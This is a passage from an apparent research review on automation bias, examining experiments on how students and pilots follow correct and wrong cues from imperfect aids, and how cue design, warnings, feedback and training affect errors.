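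The students' overall scores make their behaviour look less foolish. Those with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. A student who obeyed every prompt and did nothing else would have scored 88, which is still better than the average without the aid, though a student who checked every prompt and kept watching the gauges could have scored close to 100.

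Skitka and her colleagues attribute the errors to automation bias. According to Aviation Today's summary of their reasons, people prefer to avoid mental effort, work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task, and may treat the computer as an authority. Reduced responsibility has the most support in this experiment. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more false prompts, with a correlation of 0.66. The evidence for reduced effort is weaker. Students with and without the aid reported trying equally hard, and those with it did no better at the joystick task, so they don't seem to have put the attention they saved into it.

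### Not checking, or checking and following anyway

The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which the article links to complacency and negligence, people follow a cue without checking easily available evidence against it. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the cue anyway.

To find out which of these had happened, Skitka gave people written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying an aircraft with a damaged engine. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They usually went with the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. A second group,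 who read a similar story about a car, also showed no overall preference. Skitka concludes that people in the button-pressing experiment probably hadn't checked the gauges, since people who saw both pieces of information didn't discount the gauges.

This is reasonable evidence for the weak form, but reading a scenario is very different from monitoring a screen. The students had no joystick to manage, and the scenario stated the exact reliability of both sources. Someone who sees that a gauge doesn't match the computer and has only a second to respond may still follow the computer. The average also masks differences between people, because many students in the aircraft scenario consistently favoured either the computer or the gauges.

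Experienced pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet nearly all of them shut down an engine. They said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the rule but didn't apply it, much like Conejo's pilots, who had read that highlights could be wrong. Aviation Today doesn't report whether the pilots checked the other indicators before shutting down the engine.

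A pilot can tell whether a prompt is false with one look at a gauge, but even a pilot who checked carefully could mistake one of Conejo's foils for the target. Pilots who followed a wrong highlight may therefore have weighed the evidence and misjudged it, which neither form of automation bias describes well.

### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 that people do worse with an aid than with none when its reliability is below about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe cite the same work for a threshold of around 75%, and add that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even though they would do better to ignore it.

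The estimate came from an informal meta-analysis, which pooled the results of sixteen earlier studies. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) in *Separation Management*, a study was included only if participants knew, from training or instructions, that the aid could be wrong and had access to all the information the aid used. The study also had to include a condition with no aid.

The threshold is relevant to why people follow doubtful cues because participants had all the information themselves and knew the aid made mistakes. They could have ignored a bad aid and performed about as well as people without one. If they did worse, they must have kept using it or let it distract them.

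The threshold is very uncertain. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis more formally with 12 studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and estimated the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. An aid that is right half of the time could therefore be above or below the threshold.

A warning system's measured reliability also depends on whether researchers count the times it correctly gave no warning. Rein and colleagues assessed a program that warns air traffic controllers about aircraft that may come too close to each other. Its reliability was above the top of the confidence interval when they gave it credit for all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below the bottom when they didn't.

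A highlight's validity doesn't include cases where the aid stays silent, so these thresholds don't apply to it directly. The closest measure for an alarm is the share of its alerts that are correct. Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between that share and how much the aid helped.

A single threshold is also misleading because people's unaided accuracy varies so much between tasks. An aid that is right 70% of the time could help someone who would be right only half the time alone. It would probably harm Conejo's pilots, who were right 80% of the time without a highlight, unless they became much better at rejecting wrong highlights.

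## Do people rely on a cue more when the unaided task is harder?

In one experiment, pilots relied on an imperfect traffic alert more when the traffic was hard to judge, but the wrong alerts did them no measurable harm. In other experiments, unreliable marks hurt performance more when targets were distant or the background was cluttered, though not always because people followed the wrong marks. None of these experiments fully tests the 1999 claim that pilots follow wrong cues because the task is hard without them.

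### What a test would need

To test this, an experimenter would need an easy and a hard version of the same task, each including trials with no cue, a correct cue and a wrong cue. If people follow cues more when the task is harder, wrong cues should reduce their accuracy more in the hard version.

That prediction can fail even if the explanation is right. Suppose that people accept a share $f$ of wrong cues and search as well as usual when they reject one. If their unaided accuracy is $u$, their accuracy with a wrong cue is $(1-f)u$, so

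$$\text{cost} = fu \qquad\text{and}\qquad f = \frac{\text{cost}}{u}$$

Suppose people accept 40% of wrong cues in both the easy and hard versions of a task, and their unaided accuracy is 95% in the easy version and 60% in the hard one. Wrong cues then lower accuracy by 38 percentage points in the easy version but only 24 in the hard one, because people had fewer correct answers to lose. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the unaided accuracy corrects for this. Counting how often people choose the marked object would be better still, because it measures reliance directly.

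The cue also has to be equally valid in both versions. A program that recognises targets will probably make more mistakes in cluttered scenes, and people who notice this have good reason to trust it less there.

A task can be hard for a pilot because the target is difficult to recognise or because the pilot is busy with something else. A pilot may look carefully at a distant hangar and still be unsure what it is, or may be too busy talking to a controller to look at a building that would be easy to recognise. In their drone study, Wickens and colleagues treat these as separate sources of workload and expect automation to help more as either one increases. They cite Maltz and Shinar (2003) for the effect of a harder task. But a larger average benefit doesn't show that people rely on cues more when the task is harder, because correct cues can help more on a hard task even if people accept no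 more of the wrong ones.

### Traffic that is hard to judge

Xu and colleagues had 24 pilots watch encounters between their own aircraft and an intruder on a traffic display. The pilots estimated how close the intruder would come and when. A three-level alert classified the expected distance, correctly on 83% of trials. Half of the wrong alerts were misses and half were false alarms, and the errors varied in size. A comparison group of pilots judged the same encounters without alerts.

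About half of the pilots with alerts depended on them to improve their estimates of distance, and they did so more on the difficult encounters. *Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System* (Xu, Wickens and Rantanen, 2005), an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the pilots who benefited from the alerts did so only on difficult encounters.

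The researchers seem to have inferred that pilots depended on the alerts from the quality of the pilots' estimates, which is a less direct measure than counting how often they agreed with the alerts. A skilled pilot who ignored the alerts could also have beaten the comparison group, but would have done so whether the alert was right or wrong. The pilots in this experiment did better only when the alert was right, so they probably used the alerts.

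This is the best evidence that reliance rises with difficulty. Xu and colleagues nevertheless found that wrong alerts did not harm pilots' performance compared with pilots who had no alerts, although greater reliance should make wrong alerts more harmful on difficult encounters. They suggest that the alerts led pilots to inspect the traffic more closely. Pilots who respond to an alert by checking the traffic again can benefit from correct alerts and still notice wrong ones.

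The lack of harm is less certain than the benefit. Only about 17% of trials had a wrong alert, and these included both large and small misses and false alarms. A small error would have misled even a trusting pilot only slightly. Half of the pilots also seem not to have used the alerts much, which would make any harm look smaller in the average.

Even so, pilots with alerts underestimated the time left before the closest approach. This error might make a pilot manoeuvre early, which is usually safer than manoeuvring late, but the researchers asked pilots only to give estimates, not to manoeuvre.

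It is also unclear how far the result extends to Conejo's red highlights. The alert gave a category, which the pilots could check by watching both aircraft move on the display. Conejo's pilots had to match a remembered map to a hill, and watching the hill for longer might not have shown them whether it was the right one.

### Poorly organised screens

The Space Shuttle experiment by Rudisill and colleagues came closest to the ideal design, because each person searched both the poorly organised and the tidier format with correct highlights, wrong highlights and no highlights.

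The statistical interaction between format and highlighting was significant, so difficulty changed how much correct highlights helped. It did not change the harm from wrong highlights, which was not reliable in either format.

This is evidence against the idea that harder searches make wrong cues more harmful, but it applies only to the time people lose by looking at a wrong highlight first. The experiment can't show whether people would be more likely to accept a wrong highlight if the object under it resembled the target.

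### Distant tanks

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, used targets that people could confuse with other objects. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland with trees and houses. Tank icons floated above some of the objects, as they might in a soldier's headset. Each person used six marking systems in turn, with reliability ranging from 25% to 100%, and also searched some pictures without icons.

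For half of the participants, the systems failed to mark some tanks but made no other errors. For the rest, the systems marked every tank but also put tank icons on some houses. The task was harder at greater distances, where tanks and houses looked smaller and were harder to tell apart.

The false marks did more harm than the missing ones. When the system wrongly marked houses, people missed more tanks than they did with no icons, even when it made relatively few errors. They also clicked on more objects that weren't tanks. Both effects were stronger at a distance. When the system only failed to mark some tanks, people compensated and did no worse than they did without it.

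Every tank these people missed had an icon above it, so someone who relied completely on the icons would have clicked every icon and missed no tanks. The extra misses must therefore come from people rejecting or overlooking correct icons. That is closer to relying too little than to relying too much, so the result fits the difficulty explanation less well than it first appears to.

The wrong clicks are better evidence that people followed false marks. Monfort and colleagues report that people became more likely to accept false marks as the system became less reliable, whereas studies usually find that frequent false alarms make people ignore an alarm. However, they measured the share of clicks that landed on something other than a tank, which depends on how many tanks and marked houses the pictures contain.

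| Reliability | Tanks in the block | Marked houses in the block | Wrong clicks if behaviour never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 30 | 6 | 2% |
| 25% | 9 | 27 | 24% |

The last column assumes that people always click 95% of the tanks and 10% of the marked houses. The share of wrong clicks still rises twelvefold, even though people are no more willing to believe a false mark. The apparent increase in compliance could therefore come largely from how the share is calculated.

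The same problem affects the distance result, but less severely. If people clicked only 70% of distant tanks, the share of clicks that were wrong at 25% reliability would rise from 24% to 30%, even if they treated marked houses no differently. People may well have accepted more false marks at a distance, but the share of wrong clicks exaggerates the increase.

People who were shown false marks spent less time on each picture as reliability fell, and they reported less mental drain than people whose system missed tanks. The researchers suspect that those faced with many false marks gave up. But at 25% reliability, the pictures with false marks contained an average of one tank each, compared with four at 100%, so people would have needed less time anyway because they had fewer tanks to click.

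The marks had to be more reliable to improve performance on distant tanks than on near ones, which suggests that difficulty changes how good an aid has to be. A simple comparison of accuracies would predict the opposite, because someone who does badly alone should gain even from a mediocre aid. Monfort and colleagues suggest that people are worse at checking marks on distant objects, so each false mark harms performance more. They also cite a 2001 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which an aid's unreliability affected performance only on difficult tasks.

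Neither group trusted the icons more than they trusted themselves, and their average trust was similar whether the system marked houses or missed tanks. This makes low self-confidence a weaker explanation for the wrong clicks. But the researchers asked about trust only after sets of pictures that mixed near and distant tanks, so people may have trusted themselves less on the distant ones.

### Cluttered radar images

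The 1997 radar study by See and colleagues varied the background more. Twelve observers looked for a missile launcher in 180 radar images, once with four cue boxes on each image and once without. Every image also contained a communications van and a truck that resembled the launcher. The vehicles stood on open ground, beside a line of trees or among scattered pines and bushes, where the clutter was worst. None of the observers had used radar operationally, though most had taken part in similar experiments.

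Overall accuracy was 79% both with and without the boxes, while average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. Accuracy rose to 88% when the boxes marked all three vehicles, was 80% when they marked only the launcher and the truck, and fell to 71% when all four boxes lay on background.

The results for each site show how this depended on clutter. Each cell gives accuracy, with average confidence in brackets:

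| Site | No boxes | All boxes false | Launcher and truck marked | All three vehicles marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95% (5.1) | 100% (5.1) | 95% (4.9) | 86% (5.0) |
| Line of trees | 80% (4.2) | 61% (4.0) | 91% (4.9) | 96% (4.6) |
| Scattered trees | 63% (3.1) | 51% (2.5) | 53% (4.3) | 82% (4.6) |

False boxes did not reduce accuracy on open ground, where the observers were nearly always right without help. They reduced it by 19 percentage points beside the line of trees and by 12 among the scattered trees, which are 24% and 19% of unaided accuracy. So false boxes seem to have become harmful once the search was moderately difficult, with no sign that they became more harmful when it was very difficult. The observers differed so much from one another that the two true losses could easily be equal.

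The comparison is seriously flawed because the unaided figures average all 60 images from a site, while the other three columns each cover a different set of 20. On open ground, observers were right every time when the boxes were false but only 86% of the time when the boxes marked every vehicle. Helpful boxes seem unlikely to cause more errors than false ones, so the sets of images probably differed in difficulty. The observers had also seen each set without boxes, so See and colleagues could have avoided this problem by comparing results within each set. They instead compared each set with the average of all the unaided images.

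The observers also don't seem to have followed the false boxes confidently. Among the scattered trees, they were less confident with four false boxes than with none. When they found the launcher, they took 14.5 seconds, compared with 8.6 without boxes. They apparently noticed that the boxes were poor and kept searching, unlike Conejo's pilots, whose confidence hardly changed.

The column with the launcher and the truck marked looks more like Conejo's result. Among the scattered trees, observers were right 53% of the time, about what they would get by guessing between the two vehicles, yet they were much more confident than without boxes. The boxes may have narrowed the choice to the launcher and the similar-looking truck without helping anyone tell them apart, and the observers may have taken this narrowing as confirmation. If so, a wrong mark on the truck misled them more than marks on trees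 did, at least in how confident they felt.

This remains a guess, because See and colleagues report whether each choice was correct but not how many wrong choices fell inside a box. We can't tell from their results whether an observer who chose wrongly had accepted a false box or had rejected it and then clicked on a different wrong object.

Their review of earlier work includes a 1991 experiment by Adams in which people identified ships in images with three levels of distortion, using an aid that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. The aid helped most when it was accurate and the images were highly distorted. This fits the other evidence that a good aid helps more on a hard task, but we can learn little from it about the effect of wrong advice, because the comparison combined correct and incorrect advice.

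They also review another ship experiment, in which Kibbe and Weisgerber gave people 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to identify each ship with an aid that was 50%, 70% or 90% accurate. The time limit did not affect how accurately people answered. A pilot who has to find the target before identifying it might still do worse under such short limits.

### When another task takes the pilot's attention

Wickens and colleagues kept the judgment simple in their drone experiment but made the pilots busy. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. Some failures occurred during ordinary flight, and others occurred while the pilot was steering a camera to inspect a target, which made the gauges much harder to monitor.

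The pilots had no alert, a perfect alert, or one of two alerts that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
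| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

When workload was low, pilots with an imperfect alert did no worse than pilots without one and responded faster, but when workload was high, they did far worse. The interaction between workload and type of alert was strong for detection (F = 7.91, p < 0.01), although the test's degrees of freedom imply that it covered only about 30 of the 39 pilots.

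This is the largest effect of difficulty in any of these experiments, but eye tracking suggests that pilots in the group with frequent false alarms were ignoring the alert. When an alert sounded during camera work, pilots with the perfect alert took an average of 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges, and those with frequent false alarms took 16 seconds. They then seem to have spent about another 7.5 seconds checking the gauges before they responded. A failure lasted only 30 seconds, so this delay left little time to catch it. Alerts accompanied nine of the ten failures in this group, so pilots could have detected most of them by checking the gauges whenever an alert sounded.

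Pilots in the group with frequent misses looked at the gauges within 4 seconds of an alert, so they clearly believed it when it sounded. During ordinary flight they spent 18.6% of their looking time on the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots without any alert, which suggests that they did not miss failures by assuming that silence meant all was well.

The eye-tracking data can't show whether these pilots became more reliant when they were busy. The researchers measured the share of time spent looking at the gauges only under low workload, and the delay before looking only under high workload. A fair test would use the same measure at both levels. The delays also call for some caution, since pilots without an alert took 19 seconds on average to look at the gauges but 11.5 seconds to respond. The two averages presumably cover different sets of failures, because the pilots had to look at a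 gauge to know that it had failed.

### Gunners who also operate a robot

*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) used cues that pointed to a place, so it is closer to target cueing than the drone study is. Twenty-four students each acted as the gunner of a moving armoured vehicle. Red dots around a diagram of the vehicle and vibrations from a belt indicated the direction of hostile soldiers. At the same time, the students answered questions over a simulated radio and looked for other targets through a robot's camera.

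Workload had three levels, set by what the students did with the robot. They watched its video, watched the video and examined still images that it sent back, or steered it themselves. They rated steering as the most demanding.

Both groups' cues were 60% reliable, but their validity differed greatly. One group received cues for all ten hostile targets and eight false cues, so the validity was 56%. The other received only two cues, both correct, so the validity was 100%, but the system missed the other eight targets.

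| | Watching video | Examining images | Steering the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (out of 100) | 61 | 70 | 78 |
| Hostile targets found with frequent false cues | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| Hostile targets found with frequent misses | 61% | 53% | 50% |

A gunner in the second group who looked only where the system pointed would have found 20% of the targets. The average gunner found half of them even while steering the robot, so gunners were still searching on their own. Gunners with frequent false cues found far fewer than the ten cued targets, so they weren't following every cue.

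Individual students differed greatly, which the averages do not show. Before the experiment, the students filled in a questionnaire about how well they could focus and switch their attention. Those who reported poor control did better with frequent false cues than with frequent misses, apparently because they followed the cues and found the targets that the cues marked. They did badly with frequent misses, which suggests that they waited for cues that never came. Students who reported good control did better with frequent misses than with frequent false cues. The interaction between attention control and type of error was significant (F = 7.36, p < 0.05), but each of the four combinations contained only a handful of people.

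Chen and Terrence also see a sign that reliance rose with workload in the group with frequent misses. As the robot task became more demanding, students with poor attentional control found fewer targets, while those with good control found about the same number. This trend was not significant, and the group had only 12 people.

Even a significant drop in targets found would not have shown that the gunners were relying on the cues more. The experiment had no condition without cues, and in an earlier experiment by Chen and Joyner, gunners without cues also found fewer targets as the robot task became harder. A busy gunner has less time to look around, with or without a cue. If gunners were relying on the cues more, they would keep finding the targets that the system marked and miss more of those that it didn't. Researchers would therefore need to report results for marked and unmarked targets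 separately.

The two groups of students reported similar trust in the system, which adds to the evidence that stated trust poorly predicts whether people will follow a cue. The comparison also suggests that the ability to divide attention may affect reliance as much as task difficulty does. About half of the pilots in the traffic experiment made little use of the alerts even on hard encounters, so when average reliance rises with difficulty, only some people may be relying more.

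### Which results support the difficulty explanation?

The explanation is that a harder task makes people rely more on the cue, and that this reliance makes wrong cues more harmful. No experiment supports both claims.

| Experiment | Source of difficulty | Did reliance rise? | Did wrong advice do more harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Traffic that was hard to judge | Yes, among about half of the pilots | No harm detected |
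| Rudisill and colleagues | Poorly organised screens | Not measured separately | No reliable cost at either level |
| Monfort and colleagues | Distance | Unclear, because people also missed correctly marked tanks | Yes |
| See and colleagues | Background clutter | Not measured | Apparently, but the images differed |
| Wickens and colleagues | A second task | No common measure at both levels | Yes, but partly because pilots ignored alerts |
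| Chen and Terrence | A second task | A non-significant trend in some people | No unaided trials to compare |

The traffic experiment supports the first part of the explanation and counts against the second. The Space Shuttle experiment also counts against the second part, but only for searches where people can easily recognise a wrong highlight. The tank and radar experiments favour the second part, since false marks did more damage in harder searches. In both, the objects were difficult to tell apart. These results fit the idea that difficulty matters most when people can't tell whether a mark is right by looking more closely. Flaws in how the researchers counted clicks and compared images make the size of the effect uncertain.

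We can't tell from the two workload experiments whether people rely on a cue more when the task is harder. They show that an imperfect aid can harm performance much more when people are busy, but a pilot ignoring a true alert needs a different explanation from a pilot following a false cue.

People also follow wrong advice on easy tasks. Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the false prompts on a task that students without the aid did almost perfectly, and Conejo's pilots were usually right when they had no highlight. A harder search still probably made some of her pilots readier to accept a red hill, since participants in the traffic experiment relied on the cue more on difficult trials. To find out how much difficulty contributed, researchers would have to repeat her experiment with foils that were easy to reject on some routes and nearly identical to the target on others, and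 record how often pilots chose each foil with and without a highlight.

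## Which designs and training reduce the harm of a wrong cue?

People rejected a wrong object more often when the cue was a picture of the target than when it was an arrow, but they searched much more slowly. Changing how precisely a cue showed a location made little measurable difference when the cue was wrong, and adding a second cue slightly increased errors. Warnings alone seem to do little. Calculations suggest that people would reject more wrong cues if the system displayed its confidence in each one, or if they had practised telling targets from non-targets.

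Most of the evidence on the form of the cue comes from students at Colorado State University, not from pilots. In the experiments of the late 1990s, pilots tested two remedies, Conejo's blinking landmark and a traffic display that drew attention to its predictor's inaccuracy. Neither clearly made the pilots rely less on wrong cues.

### An arrow, a map or a picture

For their 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues built 48 objects from coloured toy blocks and spread them around half a room, on the floor, a table and a shelf. On each trial, a student studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then looked for it through a headset. The 56 students searched without help and with three kinds of cue:

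- The arrow pointed towards the target however the wearer's head turned, and became a circle when the wearer looked at the target.
- The minimap showed all the objects from above, with a yellow box around the target.
- The icon was a picture of the target. It stayed in view throughout the search but gave no hint of where the target was.

Half of the students always received correct cues. For the other half, each cue was wrong on two of its 12 trials. On those trials the target was missing, and the room contained a foil that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The arrow and the minimap led to the foil. The correct response was to select a blue block that meant "not present".

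Without a cue, students were right 65% of the time. The cues changed their performance as follows:

| Cue | Time compared with no cue | Accuracy, right cue | Accuracy, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | About 10 seconds faster | 89% | 13% |
| Minimap | 4 to 8 seconds faster | Not stated | Close to the arrow's |
| Icon | About 5 seconds slower | 80% | 43% |

The times are approximate because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Warden and colleagues report that the minimap was 4 seconds faster than no cue, but also that it was 2 seconds slower than the arrow, which would make it 8 seconds faster than no cue. They also write in one place that students correctly reported a missing target on 57% of the icon trials, but this appears to be the error rate.

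The accuracy gap between the arrow and the icon is large but comes from few trials. Each of the 28 students saw two wrong cues of each type, so accuracies of 13% and 43% correspond to about 7 and 24 correct answers out of 56. The reported t of 9.50 can't be right for these figures, because a 30-point gap between scores based on two trials each couldn't produce a t above about 6.4. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, since treating every answer as independent gives a t of about 3.7.

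A bigger problem for the comparison is that the icon was never wrong. It showed the object the student had been asked to find, even when that object was missing. So the experiment compared a misleading pointer with an accurate picture. It shows that an accurate picture helps people notice a missing target, but not that people would resist a picture of the wrong object.

The share of errors that the cues caused is also uncertain. Warden and colleagues estimate it by comparing the errors on these trials with the overall error rate without a cue. But concluding that a target is missing is harder than finding one that is present, especially when a near copy is in the room. Students without a cue may have done much worse than 65% on such trials. Judging by the number of foils, the experiment probably included a few such trials without a cue, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

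### Why the arrow cost so much when it was wrong

Warden and colleagues attribute the result to how people confirm that they have found the target. Students who follow the arrow compare the object with their memory of a picture they saw several seconds earlier, while students with the icon can look back and forth between the object and the picture. The icon also makes students compare several objects with the picture, whereas the arrow points to only one.

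They also argue that the arrow is especially compelling because it seems to belong to the real scene. They link this to the "lumberjack" principle ("the higher the tree, the harder it falls"), which is that the more an automated aid helps when right, the more harm it does when wrong.

The minimap results count against the argument about realism. The minimap was a flat map fixed to the display and took more effort to use than the arrow, yet students did almost equally badly when either cue was wrong. Both cues showed a location, but the student had to check the object there from memory. The same was true of Conejo's red highlight, which was on a map below the pilot's line of sight.

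Earlier work gives some support to the idea that headsets make wrong cues more persuasive. Warden and colleagues describe an experiment in which soldiers used a cue that was 85% reliable, shown either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. The arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right, and did more harm when it marked something that wasn't a target. Warden and colleagues attribute this to Yeh and Wickens's 2001 paper, but the description better fits a comparison of head-up and head-down displays that Yeh, Merlo, Wickens and Brandenburg published in 2003. If the finding holds for pilots, moving the cue to a head-down display would give some protection against wrong cues, but pilots would spend more time looking down.

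The icon's own effect on search time seems to depend on the objects. In their earlier room search, which used 32 simpler objects, Warden and colleagues measured average times of 6.7 seconds with the minimap, 9.2 with the icon and about 10 without a cue. The icon was slightly faster than no cue in that experiment and clearly slower in the later one. People probably spend longer comparing objects with a picture when there are more objects and they look more alike.

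### More precise cues, and more of them

In a dissertation, Warden tested whether the precision and number of cues matter. In three experiments, students searched an outdoor scene for a particular object, such as a rock or a plastic bottle. The first experiment used a very wide desktop screen (47 students analysed), the second a headset that projected the scene in front of the wearer (33), and the third a virtual path that the student moved forward along (40).

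Each student completed one set of trials with perfect cues and another in which one cue in six was wrong. A wrong cue marked another object while the real target was still in the scene, so the students could have corrected the error by searching further.

| | Desktop | Headset | Virtual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with no cue | 13% | 25% | 48% |
| Errors with a right cue | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Errors with a wrong cue | 25% | 51% | 58% |
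| Errors added by a wrong cue, in percentage points | 11 | 26 | 10 |
| Estimated share of wrong cues accepted | 13% | 35% | 19% |

The last row shows estimated reliance, calculated as before by dividing the lost accuracy by the unaided accuracy. Warden compares wrong cues with right ones, and so concludes that the bias towards cued objects was strongest on the virtual path. Compared with no cue, however, a wrong cue did the most harm in the headset. Students on the virtual path made many errors even without a cue, so their accuracy had less room to fall when the cue was wrong.

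The headset showed only 43 degrees of the scene at a time. Warden suggests that this narrow view led people to defer to the cue, since checking the alternatives meant turning their heads. If so, a wider view might reduce the harm without changing the cue, but she didn't test this by varying the field of view.

Warden's wrong cues also did less harm than the arrow in the 2023 experiment, where students were wrong 87% of the time. One likely reason is that the arrow pointed to an object designed to look almost identical to a target that was absent, while Warden's cues marked some other object in the scene. A designer who tests a display with errors that are easy to reject will therefore underestimate the harm from a recognition program that confuses similar objects.

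#### Does a vaguer cue protect people?

Some of Warden's cues were local and marked the object itself with a small arrow, a highlight or a line to it from the centre of the view. Others were global and gave a general direction, with an arrow in the centre of the view or a minimap. Global cues might do less harm when they are wrong because they leave people more of the search to do.

Students clearly did worse on average with global cues than with local ones. They were 1.1 seconds slower in the headset and 2.9 seconds slower on the virtual path, and they made more errors. Global cues also didn't clearly reduce the harm of a wrong cue. In the headset, students made about as many errors with a wrong guidance line as with a wrong global arrow or minimap. On the virtual path, the harm from a wrong guidance line was between 9 percentage points smaller and 28 points larger than the harm from a wrong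 global arrow. The global arrow may therefore be substantially less harmful when wrong, but the experiment doesn't show that it is.

Warden's global cues still singled out one object, though, since the arrow led to it and the minimap put a box around it. A mark that covered several objects would force the person to choose between them. Laboratory work by Greenwood and Parasuraman, which Warden reviews, suggests that a larger, less precise cue works better when the cue is unreliable.

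Such a mark might not add much search time. If each inspection takes a third of a second, the search formula suggests that finding the target among five marked objects would take only about a third of a second longer than checking a single marked object. A wide mark would still cover the target if the system had the position slightly wrong, but not if the system had mistaken a building on the other side of the valley for the target.

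#### Two cues that share one mistake

Warden expected a global and a local cue together to work better than either alone, because the global cue would show people which way to turn and the local cue would show them where to stop. In the headset, people took 4.0 seconds on average with both cues, compared with 4.8 with local cues alone. On the desktop and the virtual path, where people could see more of the scene at once, adding a global cue to a local one made almost no difference.

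When the system was wrong, both cues marked the same wrong object, and students made more errors with two cues than with one across the three experiments. The difference was small, between about 1 and 9 percentage points.

The second cue may have looked like confirmation. Suppose that two independent systems are each right 83% of the time, and that each picks one of 17 other objects at random when it is wrong. If both mark the same object, the probability that it is the target is more than 99%. But if one system draws both marks, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability is still 83%. Warden suggests that designers could use extra cues to convey how certain the system is. That would help only if each cue were based on separate evidence, such as camera images for one and radar for the other.

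The guidance line makes a second cue largely unnecessary because it shows both the direction and the exact location. With perfect cues in the headset, students took 2.9 seconds and made errors on 1.6% of trials using the line alone, compared with 2.8 seconds and 1.0% using the best pair of cues.

### Letting people keep looking

Warden's scenes sometimes also contained a bomb, which the system never cued and which students had to select as well as the routine target. Students missed the bomb more often when the routine target had a cue, but the difference across the three experiments could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 more. Pairs of cues seemed no worse than single ones.

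This effect is much smaller than the one Yeh and colleagues found for nuclear devices, perhaps partly because searches in their study ended with the first report. Warden's students could select the routine target, keep looking and then select the bomb. If people had missed the nuclear devices mainly because the search ended too soon, letting the search continue should have reduced the loss.

The experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure, and Warden's students still missed about half of the bombs or more. But researchers could easily test the remedy by comparing a display that keeps the scene available after the pilot has designated a target with one that moves straight on to the attack. Keeping the scene available would take extra seconds, which a fast approach may not allow.

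### Warnings, feedback and practice

In the 2023 experiment, one group of students was told that the cues might be unreliable, and the other that they were always right. The two groups took about the same time on average (p = 0.82), even though the first group's average included the trials with wrong cues, on which students were slower. So the warning and a few actual errors don't seem to have made students check much more when the cues were right.

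Students in Warden's later experiments were somewhat more cautious. On the virtual path, they took 9.3 seconds with a right cue when other cues in the set could be wrong, and 8.2 seconds when every cue in the set was right. They also made slightly more errors, 13% instead of 10%. In the headset, the extra time was only about 0.2 seconds. Warden didn't test these particular differences, but they give a rough idea of how much doubting a right cue worsens performance.

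Checking can cause errors even when the cue is perfect. In the 2023 experiment, students whose cues were always right could have scored 100% by following them, but even with the best cue they scored only 92%. The instructions had told them to make sure that each object was the one in the picture, and they must sometimes have rejected the right object or selected another by mistake.

Telling people a cue's exact reliability would help those who overestimate it. But a fairly reliable cue deserves a lot of trust, so people who know the true figure would still accept some wrong cues. Under the signal detection assumptions used earlier, with a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.35, a pilot who correctly believed that a cue was right 83% of the time and used the information as well as possible would accept 97% of the right cues and 70% of the wrong ones. This assumes that accepting a foil is no worse than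 rejecting the target.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct an overestimate. Without feedback, a person learns about an error only by catching it. If the cue's true validity is $v$ and the person accepts a share $f$ of the wrong cues, the cue will seem to have a validity of

$$v' = 1-(1-v)(1-f)$$

If 83% of a system's cues are correct, a person who accepts 87% of the wrong ones will notice only about one error in every 45 cues. The system will seem to be correct about 98% of the time, which gives the person a reason to keep accepting its cues. Someone who accepts 35% of the wrong cues will think the system is correct about 89% of the time. These estimates ignore correct cues that the person mistakenly rejects.

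Feedback breaks this circle by revealing the errors that the person missed, which may help explain why Schuler's participants improved their strategy. Warden's students received feedback during practice in the last two experiments, but she doesn't mention any in the main trials. The students each encountered 11 to 15 wrong cues, so rarity wasn't the problem, but they may have learned nothing from many of them.

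Pilots who get no feedback in combat would have to get it in training. If the system is reliable, instructors would need to plant errors, because trainees would rarely see one in ordinary practice. If cues are right 99% of the time, a trainee would need about 230 of them for a 90% chance of seeing at least one error.

Planted errors could also make pilots too suspicious. Suppose a pilot trains with a cue that is wrong one time in six, then flies with one that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the pilot still behaves as though the cue were 83% valid, the same model predicts that the pilot will reject the true target about three more times in every 100 cues and accept only about 0.3 fewer foils. This would be worthwhile only if accepting a foil were about ten times as bad as rejecting the target, which may well be true of bombing the wrong building but probably isn't true of following a wrong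 cue in a warehouse.

Training people to tell the target from a foil should have a better balance of gains and losses. An instructor might show trainees pairs of similar hangars and point out the features that distinguish them, such as the position of the doors. If this raised $d'$ from 1.35 to 2, a pilot who knew that the cue was 83% valid would accept 42% of the wrong cues instead of 70%, and still accept 96% of the right ones. These figures don't show how much practice that improvement would take.

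### Showing how confident the system is in each cue

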